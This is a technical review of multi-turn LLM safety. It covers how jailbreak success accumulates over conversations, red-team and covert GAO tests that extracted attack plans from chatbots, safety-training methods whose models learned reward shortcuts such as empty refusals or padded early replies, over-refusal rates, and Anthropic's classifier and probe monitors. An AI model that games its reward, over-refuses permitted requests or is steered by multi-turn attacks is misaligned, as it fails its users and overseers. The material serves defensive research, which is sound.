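Studies of long conversations usually report that safety falls as the conversation continues, and many readers conclude that the safeguards weaken. This doesn't follow. Suppose a model has a constant 5% chance of giving an unsafe reply at every turn, however long the conversation has lasted. The chance that all of the first $n$ replies are safe is

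$$(1 - 0.05)^n$$

After 20 turns, only about 36% of conversations are still free of unsafe replies, even though the model is equally likely to give an unsafe reply at every turn. The share falls because each turn is another chance for an unsafe reply.

It helps to separate three quantities. The per-turn rate is the share of replies at turn $t$ that are unsafe. The cumulative rate is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply by turn $t$. The third is what statisticians call the hazard:

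$$h_t = \Pr(\text{reply } t \text{ is unsafe} \mid \text{replies } 1, \ldots, t-1 \text{ were all safe})$$

In the example, the hazard stays at 5% while the cumulative rate rises to 64%. If each failure is an isolated slip, the per-turn rate also stays at 5%, so a rising per-turn rate looks like good evidence of weakening.

However, a model that has given one unsafe reply may keep giving them, because that reply is now part of the input. If every later reply is also unsafe, the per-turn rate climbs to 64% as well, even though the hazard stays at 5%. Only the hazard shows whether a model that has not yet given an unsafe reply is becoming more likely to do so, and few studies report it.

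### Three open-weight models over fifty replies

Salmani and Lewis measured per-turn rates by giving three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply. In a short version of the experiment, each side wrote two alternatives at every step, and the researchers scored all the resulting branches up to the sixth reply. In a long version, they followed 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request up to the fifty-first reply.

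| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth | Safe at fifty-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These rates are measured per turn, so isolated failures at a constant rate can't explain the fall. Persistent failures might explain some of it, because the researchers let conversations continue after an unsafe reply. Gemma failed 15% of the time on its first medical reply. If 15% of the remaining safe conversations had failed at each turn and never recovered, 38% would have been safe at the sixth reply, which matches the table. By the fifty-first reply almost none would have been safe, yet 15% were, so some conversations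 must have recovered or been much less likely to fail.

The four rows that begin at 100% are stronger evidence. The short experiment produced only twenty first replies for each row, but all eighty were safe. Between 39% and 57% of the sixth replies were unsafe, so later turns were clearly riskier than the first.

It is harder to say why the later replies were riskier. The first message was fixed, but the simulated user wrote the later ones and could adapt them to each refusal, so the user may have become more persuasive rather than the model weaker. Salmani and Lewis tried to separate the two explanations by scoring the user's messages as well. Over time, Llama Guard rated more of those messages safe and fewer of the replies safe. This pattern would be a problem for a check that reads only the latest user message. But it doesn't show whether the user became more persuasive, because Llama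 Guard scores harmful content and a mild follow-up can be very effective. The researchers do not claim that length alone caused the decline.

The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because they come from only two requests and one automated judge, which had been prone to false alarms in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. It may have flagged too many medical answers in particular, because the line between information and specialised advice is unclear there.

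### One request with a long document

Allowing the model only one reply avoids the problem of repeated attempts. LongSafety, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, does this with 1,543 risky instructions, each paired with related web documents averaging 5,424 words. They tested 16 models on each instruction alone and with its documents. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

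Every model did worse with the document. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% safe to 77.7%, GPT-4o from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 13.4%. The scoring exaggerates the drop because the researchers ran each long case twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted it as safe only if both replies were safe. The short version needed only one safe reply.

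If the document made no difference and the two replies were independent, the stricter scoring would still lower Haiku's score to $0.899^2$, or about 81%, so it could account for most of Haiku's drop. Llama's score would fall to about 55%, but it actually scored 13.4%, so the stricter scoring alone can't explain its drop.

The instructions themselves may account for some of what remains. Nearly a quarter of the cases ask for a summary or a rewrite, and a model with no document to summarise has little opportunity to write anything harmful. Lu and colleagues also varied the documents, and found more unsafe replies when the document was relevant to the request and when the input was longer. The second finding supports the idea that length itself does some harm, but a long document differs from a long conversation, in which the user can argue with a refusal.

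### Cisco's tests of commercial models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by the networking company Cisco, is the broadest comparison of commercial models. In May, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could respond to what the model wrote. Depending on the model, 2.19% to 64.91% of single prompts succeeded, compared with 7.89% to 88.30% of multi-turn attacks.

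The multi-turn figure is cumulative within each attack, because it records whether the attacker got there in the end. It should therefore be higher than the single-prompt figure even for a model that never weakens. If a single prompt succeeds with probability $s$ and a whole attack with probability $m$, the number of equally risky, independent attempts that would turn one into the other is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-m)}{\ln(1-s)}$$

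| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Attempts that would explain the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |

For four of the five models, five to seven attempts would be enough. GPT-5.4's ninefold increase, which Conley and Chang emphasise, would need about ten. The calculation is crude because it treats attempts as independent, whereas a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Still, it shows that most of these rises are about the size that persistence alone could produce.

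The results for Amazon's three Nova models show that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. All three models did better against multi-turn attacks, and Nova Lite's failure rate was almost 35 points lower, at 28.87%. An attacker with several attempts at the same request can't do worse than an attacker with one, so the two tests must have used material of different difficulty. Comparing a model's two scores is therefore risky, whichever is higher, and it is safer to compare models within one test.

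In one such comparison, switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut successful multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%, a much larger effect than Ri and colleagues' work on single prompts would suggest. A builder should therefore test the exact configuration that users will get. Cisco's figures are less helpful for deciding which topics need a context-aware check. Attack success rates varied from 3.70% to 61.33% between topics, but most topics had only about five attacks per model. The tests also left out the filters that companies add to their finished products.

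In July, Constantin reported another Cisco test, first covered by the *Wall Street Journal*, this one on familiar chatbots. Researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This shows that the chatbots can fail by the fifth turn, but not how often they do. The article's headline figure of 88% matches the result in Cisco's May report for Grok, which was not one of these three chatbots.

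### The GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the finished versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their makers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the tests, which took place in spring 2026. Investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tried to obtain a workable plan. They succeeded with all four platforms in under 12 hours each. Experts helped the investigators confirm that the plans were viable.

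Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but sometimes too late. One company locked the investigators' account only after its chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

Like Cisco's July result, this is a cumulative measure. It is an extreme one because each platform was tested only once and ever getting a plan counted as success. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and found that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. If each of 300 prompts had a 1% chance of producing something seriously harmful, the chance of at least one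 success would be 95%. The test therefore can't show that safeguards weakened during the conversations. This limitation hardly matters for public safety, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The thirds in the company's breakdown leave little room for openly harmful answers, yet the investigators came away with a plan. Either a few harmful answers supplied most of the plan, or some answers the company counted as benign were parts of it. In the second case, a check on single exchanges could have worked perfectly and still missed the attack.

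The companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have been just as useful, and said they had since strengthened their safeguards. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* accepts that the information was not new, but argues that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. If so, the harm came largely from putting the information together, and might not be visible in any single answer.

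### Telling weakening apart from repetition

A builder can use a fairly inexpensive control to check whether persistence within a conversation makes a particular model more likely to fail. The builder sends a harmful request once in each of 20 new chats and compares the results with 20 turns of persistence in one chat. If the model fails 5% of the time in a new chat, about 64% of such sets of 20 will contain at least one failure. If about 64% of the long conversations also contain one, the conversation has added nothing. A rate of 90% would mean that the conversation itself makes failure more likely.

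Existing data sometimes allow a rough version of this test. In the *TAF-MED* conversations about medicines, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe. If every reply had carried the same risk, about 46% of the conversations that began safely would have turned unsafe over the next two replies, but 61.4% did. Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, though the later questions may have been harder to answer safely. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

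The answer affects what to build. If failures are isolated slips, a good check on each exchange will catch them at turn 20 as well as at turn 1, and limiting repeated attempts will help. If the model keeps producing unsafe replies after the first one, it is most valuable to catch that first reply quickly and keep it out of the later input. A check on the whole conversation is most useful when the risk itself builds up over the turns, or when no single exchange contains the harm.

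## Training the model to assess the conversation before it answers

A chat model has the whole conversation in its input, but ordinary safety training focuses mostly on single requests. Several groups have therefore trained models on complete dialogues, and some also have the model write down its judgement before it answers. *ShallowDefend*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Davis and Microsoft Research, is especially useful because it compares this design with six alternatives on the same training data.

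### Assess, decide, respond

Before each reply, the model writes one short line stating what the user is probably trying to do and whether helping could cause real harm, then a second line giving its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE. The reply follows in the same output, so the decision is in the model's context for every word of it. If a user asks for an insulting poem to send a named manager anonymously every morning, the model might write that the user wants to harass a real person, then "Decision: REFUSE", then a polite refusal. The application can remove the first two lines before the user sees the reply.

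Qi and colleagues tried to extend safety training further into the reply. Ma and colleagues leave it concentrated near the start, but replace the apology there with an explicit decision.

A system prompt alone can make a model use the format, but it doesn't make the model safe. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised average safety under multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 66.3%. Most of the total improvement came from the reinforcement learning that followed.

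### Two ways to reward the decision

The researchers built harmful training conversations by applying five kinds of multi-turn attack to requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. They took an equal number of harmless ones from UltraChat, a large set of ordinary dialogues. They therefore knew the right decision for each conversation in advance, and a simple rule could reward the model:

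$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell_T = g \text{ and } a_T \neq \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_T$ is the label the model writes at the final turn $T$, $g$ is the correct label for the conversation, and $a_T$ is the reply. The rule checks only whether there is a reply, not what it contains.

The alternative reward comes from an external judge, the classifier HarmBench-13B, which takes the conversation and the final reply as input. This version allows a third decision, SAFE-REDIRECT, for replies that steer towards something harmless. The rule doesn't work with that option, because a harmful conversation would then have two acceptable labels.

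The rule uses fewer resources than a judge and keeps the judge's mistakes out of training, but it needs conversations with a clear right answer. It therefore suits deliberate attacks better than conversations with people in distress. For example, when someone who has expressed despair asks about the daily limit for paracetamol, neither plain compliance nor plain refusal is a good response.

Both rewards feed the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model goes through each conversation 16 times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $s_R$:

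$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

If 12 of the 16 attempts end with the right label, each of the 12 receives about +0.58 and each of the other four receives about −1.73, so training strongly discourages the mistakes. If all 16 attempts agree, the model learns nothing from the conversation, so the group has to be fairly large.

Two rules prevent the model from earning rewards without doing the task. If the reward depended only on the label, the model could write REFUSE and stop, so an empty reply earns nothing. When only the overall length was limited, the model learned to write such long replies to the easy early messages that it had no room left for the difficult ones. A cap of 2,048 tokens per turn prevents this.

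### Why only the last turn earns a reward

In the training attacks, the early messages are harmless and the harmful request comes last, so rewarding every turn would mostly reward easy answers. When the researchers spread the reward over all the turns, the model became less safe and refused fewer requests of every kind.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, argue against training on the last turn alone. They say that harm accumulates over a conversation and that a model trained only on endings will be unprepared for the earlier turns. Their disagreement with *ShallowDefend* partly reflects how each group trains. In *ShallowDefend*, the user's messages come from a fixed script, so a cautious early reply can't change what the user asks next. In *MTSA*, the attacker responds to each reply, so an early reply can change how the conversation ends. Real users respond too, which supports Guo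 and colleagues' argument. Rewarding the last turn also suits decomposed requests poorly, since the last part may be no more harmful than the first.

### The methods in the comparison

Two of the alternatives are standard methods applied to whole dialogues. Supervised fine-tuning used refusals in attack conversations and helpful replies in harmless ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used a safe reply $y^s$ and an unsafe reply $y^u$ to the same conversation $c$, and minimised

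$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^s \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^u \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^u \mid c)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The loss falls as the safe reply gains probability relative to the unsafe one.

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MUSE-D, which keeps this loss but chooses the pairs differently. An automated attacker explores many branches of a conversation, and the method records how often the branches through each turn end in a successful attack. It takes training pairs from the turns with a high rate, even if the reply there was harmless. MTSA takes two possible replies at one turn, continues the conversation from each to the end and scores the endings. It then trains the model to prefer one reply over the other by an amount that matches the difference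 in scores.

*SDGO* (2025) observes that models often recognise harmful text better than they avoid writing it, and rewards a model when its responses are consistent with its own judgments of what is harmful. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's internal activations. One part of its loss pushes the activations for harmful exchanges away from their original values, a second keeps those for safe exchanges where they were, and a third separates the activations for refusals from those for answers to harmless questions on sensitive topics.

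### What training achieved, and what it cost

In the tables, average safety is the share of final replies that GPT-5 mini judged safe, averaged over five sets of attack conversations. Testers wrote one of those sets, MHJ, by hand. XSTest and XSB consist of harmless requests that look dangerous, so a lower refusal rate is better. The first table covers Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Average safety | Safety on MHJ | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB |
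|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 55.1% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 46.7% | 10.4% | 34.4% |
| SDGO | 60.6% | 39.1% | 11.6% | 30.9% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 47.1% | 10.8% | 36.5% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 45.3% | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 52.0% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| *ShallowDefend*, rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
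| *ShallowDefend*, judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |

The second covers Qwen3-8B, which began with weaker protection.

| Method | Average safety | Safety on MHJ | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.9% | 35.6% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.0% | 39.4% |
| SDGO | 47.9% | 33.0% | 10.0% | 15.9% |
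| MTSA | 84.8% | 70.9% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
| MUSE-D | 85.7% | 61.5% | 20.4% | 40.9% |
| X-Boundary | 64.6% | 27.4% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| *ShallowDefend*, rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| *ShallowDefend*, judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The rule version scores higher on average safety than the other groups' methods for both models. The judge version is clearly ahead on Llama, but on Qwen it beats MUSE-D by only 1.9 points, and the paper treats the two as comparable.

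The ranking of the alternatives is less certain. X-Boundary is the best of them on Llama but among the worst on Qwen. On Qwen, DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary had almost no effect until the researchers changed their settings, while the *ShallowDefend* recipe worked unchanged. That is a practical advantage, but it also suggests that some of the alternatives were still not performing as well as they could. X-Boundary's main claimed advantage was low over-refusal. In Lu and colleagues' own tests on Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 58.5% to 16.5% and raised XSTest refusals only from 6.8% to 8.4%, whereas the refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning was 27.2%. Ma and colleagues did not reproduce that balance with their data.

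### Is the cost modest?

The counts behind the paper's percentages look worse than the "modest cost to helpfulness" it describes. Of 250 harmless requests in XSTest, the original Llama refused 25, the rule version 51, and the judge version 54. Of 340 in XSB, the original refused 102, the rule version 185, and the judge version 170. The original Qwen refused about one in six XSB requests, and the rule version refused more than half.

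Both tests consist of requests chosen to make cautious models refuse wrongly, so over-refusal in ordinary use would be much lower. Some alternatives also over-refuse about as often while providing less safety. X-Boundary refused half of XSB on Llama, and MTSA refused 38.4% of XSTest on Qwen. But it is hard to call the over-refusal "modest" when a model's users ask about medicines, security or crime.

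Two of the paper's measures understate how much the training reduces helpfulness. General ability scores hardly changed, but the researchers ran those tests as plain text completion, without the chat format that triggers the assessment and decision, so a tendency to refuse would not show up. The chart of safety against helpfulness measures helpfulness as the average of XSTest compliance and a conversation quality score, leaving out XSB. The rule version of Llama loses 6.9 points on that average and would lose 13.9 if XSB replaced XSTest.

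Adding more harmless conversations to the training mix reduced over-refusal only slightly, probably because ordinary conversations rarely touch on alarming subjects, so the model can learn to refuse by topic. Harmless conversations that closely resemble the attacks, like the minimally edited picture stories that Leng and colleagues used to test monitors, might better teach the model to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

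### Attacks written by people

MHJ is the hardest of the five sets for the trained Llama models. The rule version was safe in at least 96.6% of cases on each of the other four sets, but in only 58.5% on MHJ, where it gave harmful replies in about 223 of 537 conversations. Supervised fine-tuning reached 55.1% on MHJ, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the written decision and the reinforcement learning may have added little to imitation against attacks by people on this model. The judge version did much better, at 71.1%.

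The order reverses on Qwen, where the rule version reached 75.2% and the judge version 63.1%, below MTSA's 70.9%. Ma and colleagues could not explain why the better reward depends on the model, so a builder would have to try both.

Some of the high scores on the other sets reflect overlap with the training data, since the AdvBench tests used new requests but the same five kinds of attack. Every test also replayed fixed messages, so none shows what happens when an attacker reacts to a refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this with an attack model they trained alongside the defended one. After three rounds of training, the attack model's success rate against Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, fell from 74.5% to 23.5%.

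### When the judges disagree

All the safety figures so far depend on scoring by GPT-5 mini. When Ma and colleagues repeated the scoring with five other automated judges, the figures changed considerably. On the AdvBench conversations, the Llama model trained with X-Boundary was 99.4% safe according to StrongREJECT, an open classifier, but 36.8% safe according to Qwen3Guard. On CoSafe, another of the five sets, the original Llama, with no extra training, was 97.4% safe according to Llama Guard 3 but 42.4% safe according to StrongREJECT.

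The improvement from training was far more stable. For Llama on MHJ, with the rule as the reward:

| Judge | Safe before | Safe after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.0% | 58.5% | 20.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.5% | 69.3% | 20.8 |
| StrongREJECT | 50.9% | 74.6% | 23.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.3% | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 47.3% | 69.6% | 22.3 |
| HarmBench-13B | 49.0% | 73.0% | 24.0 |

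HarmBench-13B, one of the five extra judges, supplied the reward for training the judge version, so its good scores for that version are weak evidence. The paper describes all five judges as held out from training, but this is true only for the rule version.

Agreement among judges can also be misleading. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on replies to single-message attacks and found that, on average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. For some kinds of request, they were almost unanimous and still wrong. The replies were unusually difficult to judge, because the researchers labelled only those that another classifier had already marked as harmful. Outright refusals are much easier to judge, so the gains in the table are more credible than the absolute levels.

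Judges are least dependable when rating advice, where context matters most. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared six general models' ratings of the same replies. On questions in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give such advice. The other five models were far more lenient. A developer who trains a model against a judge adopts the judge's policy on such questions, often without deciding to.

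### What the written decision does

Ma and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the decision line affects the model's answer. The weaker is the KL measurement, in which the trained and untrained versions differed most near the decision. To score both versions on identical tokens, the researchers used a reply from the original model without the prompt, and that reply contains no assessment or decision. The match in position is therefore indirect evidence at best.

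In the forced-decision test, the researchers took 104 final messages from attacks, replaced the model's assessment with a standard text ending in a label they chose, and let the model write only the reply. When the label was REFUSE, even the models without the extra training replied safely every time. With COMPLY, those models became far less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer. The rule version of Llama was about as safe as when it chose its own label.

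The label clearly controls the reply before training, but less so afterwards, because the model has also learned to be careful in the reply itself. This makes the model safer, but a log of its decisions would not be a fully reliable record of what it told users.

Without the decision line in the format, Llama became less safe on every test, and on MHJ it did worse than the original model, even though it still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less. In Ri and colleagues' work on reasoning models, a probe could usually predict a refusal before any visible thinking. This suggests that the assessment matters less because the model's decision may be largely settled before it writes one.

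The design uses shallow alignment and doesn't remove it. When the researchers imposed REFUSE and then supplied the first few tokens of a harmful reply, the untrained models soon continued it. Trained Llama resisted longer, but its safety declined as the supplied text grew, and trained Qwen did little better than untrained Qwen. Users who can only send messages can't exploit this weakness, but a company that lets developers write the start of a reply would also need recovery examples or a separate check.

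Varying the randomness of word choice had easily broken Llama 2's safety training, but over 1,248 samples per model, no trained model switched from a refusal to COMPLY in more than 0.2% of cases. This was a fairly easy test, because the requests were direct and most of the untrained models' replies were already safe.

### Other ways to make a model deliberate

Deliberative alignment also has a model reason about safety before it replies. A strong model is given the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and answer. The developer then removes the policy and trains the same model or another one on the reasoning and answer. *STAR-1* (2025) uses this method with only about a thousand training examples. But a model can imitate the reasoning and still give a harmful answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found such failures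 in six small models, whose unsafe answers resembled what they would have written before training. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to a request that had produced an unsafe one, more than half were often safe, so the training had made the models able to answer safely but not reliably.

*TRACE* (2026) is closer to *ShallowDefend*. It trains Llama 3.1 8B to look through the conversation for signs of manipulation and then weigh an innocent and a hostile reading. It trains on every turn, not just the last. An unrelated method with the same name, *TRACE* (2026), trains only on single exchanges and relies on that training generalizing to longer conversations.

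Other researchers move the decision earlier or out of the text. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, using a safer model's refusals as a guide. *Safe Transformer* (2026) stores the decision as a single bit inside the network. Its training pairs each of 9,000 ordinary prompts with both a helpful answer and a refusal, so only the bit determines which the model writes. The bit is easy to read and override, but it doesn't include a reason that a reviewer could check.

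Developers who can't retrain a model can still add an assessment step. In *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026), the chat model proposes several guesses about the user's intent from the whole conversation. A small trained critic scores each guess by how well the coming turns are likely to go if the model acts on it. The system then picks one guess at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the score. With two guesses scored 1 and 0, it picks the first 73% of the time. The model writes several replies based on the chosen guess, and a second critic helps choose among them.

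In simulated conversations with patients, GPT-5.4 mini resisted 45.9% of attacks without reasoning and 50.0% with medium reasoning. With the critics and no reasoning, it resisted 75.5%, while its success with harmless requests fell only from 99.0% to 96.2%. Reasoning alone barely helped, so the gain came mostly from training the critics to judge the conversation. The method uses more compute because every turn requires several guesses and several complete replies.

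## Checking each reply against the request that produced it

An external classifier checks safety separately from the model that writes the reply, so developers can retrain the classifier without changing that model. Anthropic has described two generations of such classifiers in detail, with figures for their cost and failures.

### Separate checks on the request and the reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first generation in January 2025. The researchers started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of topics to block and topics to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and common medicines. A language model wrote example requests and replies for each topic. The researchers then produced more examples by translating and rephrasing these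 and adding known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. To cover a new danger, a developer changes the list and generates new examples.

Two classifiers were trained on this material. One read the request before the model answered. The other read only the reply and estimated, after every token, the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the reply.

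In automated tests on chemical weapons, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

Stopping a reply midway helps only if the user has not yet read the harmful part. To check this, Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked reply at the token where the classifier intervened, then used another model to judge whether the remaining text was harmful. It was in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. The surrounding software also matters, since a bug in the prototype had let through up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

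Scoring the request and the reply separately still had a more basic weakness. The harm in an exchange may be apparent only when the two are read together, so such a system may pass both.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

In the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the user's prompt first, then scores the exchange again as each batch of new tokens arrives. It stores its intermediate results so that it does not have to process a long prompt again with every batch.

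The researchers reused the input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and ran it on the growing exchange instead of training a new classifier. This is convenient for builders, but it complicates the comparison with the older system. The new check on replies had both more context and a larger model than the older output classifier, and the paper includes no test of an equally large classifier that reads only the reply. Because of the larger model, the exchange classifier also uses about 50% more compute than the two older classifiers together.

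### Screening with a cheaper model

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes computing. A cascade screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little computing and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about a third of its size and cost. Only the second stage could refuse, so a false alarm from the first used extra computing but did not block anyone. The first stage could therefore have a threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

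About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the first stage uses about 0.33 units on every exchange, and the second adds an average of 0.10. The first stage thus accounts for 77% of the total, so the obvious next saving was to replace it with something that used less compute.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself, without any screening, and the cascade contributed the remaining factor of roughly 1.8.

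### A probe that scores every token

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. At each token $t$, it multiplies the chat model's internal activations by learned weights and adds a constant:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from every layer of the model, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the raw score $z_t$ into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, 4 means 98% and −4 means 2%. The probe doesn't take the text as input, but the request affects every score through the activations.

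A probe adds very little computation. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is harder to train than to run because the labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later turns to making a weapon. If training penalises every token score that disagrees with the final label, the probe minimises the penalty by giving the shared opening a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is. In live use, it would then score ordinary openings as possibly harmful, and a single flag is enough to block the rest of a reply.

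The researchers made two changes to avoid this. The first is to average each score with those just before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The check averages scores over $M = 16$ tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25, so the single odd token does not raise an alarm. In live use, the check uses an exponential moving average instead, which gives more weight to recent tokens and stores only one number.

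The second change is to the loss that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty $\ell$ is the usual log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The weight $w_t$ is largest where the probe is most confident of harm, and $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ.

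A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose an exchange has just three scored positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 4.

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the harm appears at the third position | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, and the third score is a false alarm | 1.35 | 4.02 |

In the first row, the probe behaves as a builder would want, with output that stays low through the harmless opening and rises when the harm appears. Equal weights penalise it heavily for the low output in the opening, but the new weights count those positions very little. In the second row, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm, so training strongly discourages it.

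On about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage text classifier and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 one, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Removing either training change or using fewer layers made the probe worse. It also raised more false alarms than the text classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

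The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the text classifiers. Averaging its score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair using the same attacks they reported results on, which slightly inflates the figures, but an equal average was nearly as good.

### A million exchanges through the finished system

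The finished system puts the probe first. When its score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final score is −0.6. With a hypothetical refusal threshold of 0, the exchange would go ahead. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's, but only if it is fairly far from 0.

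Anthropic ran this system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. In a million exchanges, that would be:

| Step | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| The probe scores | 1,000,000 |
| Pass on the probe's score alone | 945,000 |
| Go on to the text classifier | 55,000 |
| Pass after the second stage | 54,500 |
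| Refused | 500 |

About one in 110 escalated exchanges ends in a refusal. If the probe's first threshold alone decided refusals, the system would block 55,000 exchanges instead of 500. The probe also reduces the number of exchanges the text classifier processes by a factor of about 18.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all queries refused, so it includes any real attacks the system caught. The share of harmless queries refused can't be much higher than 0.05% and may be lower.

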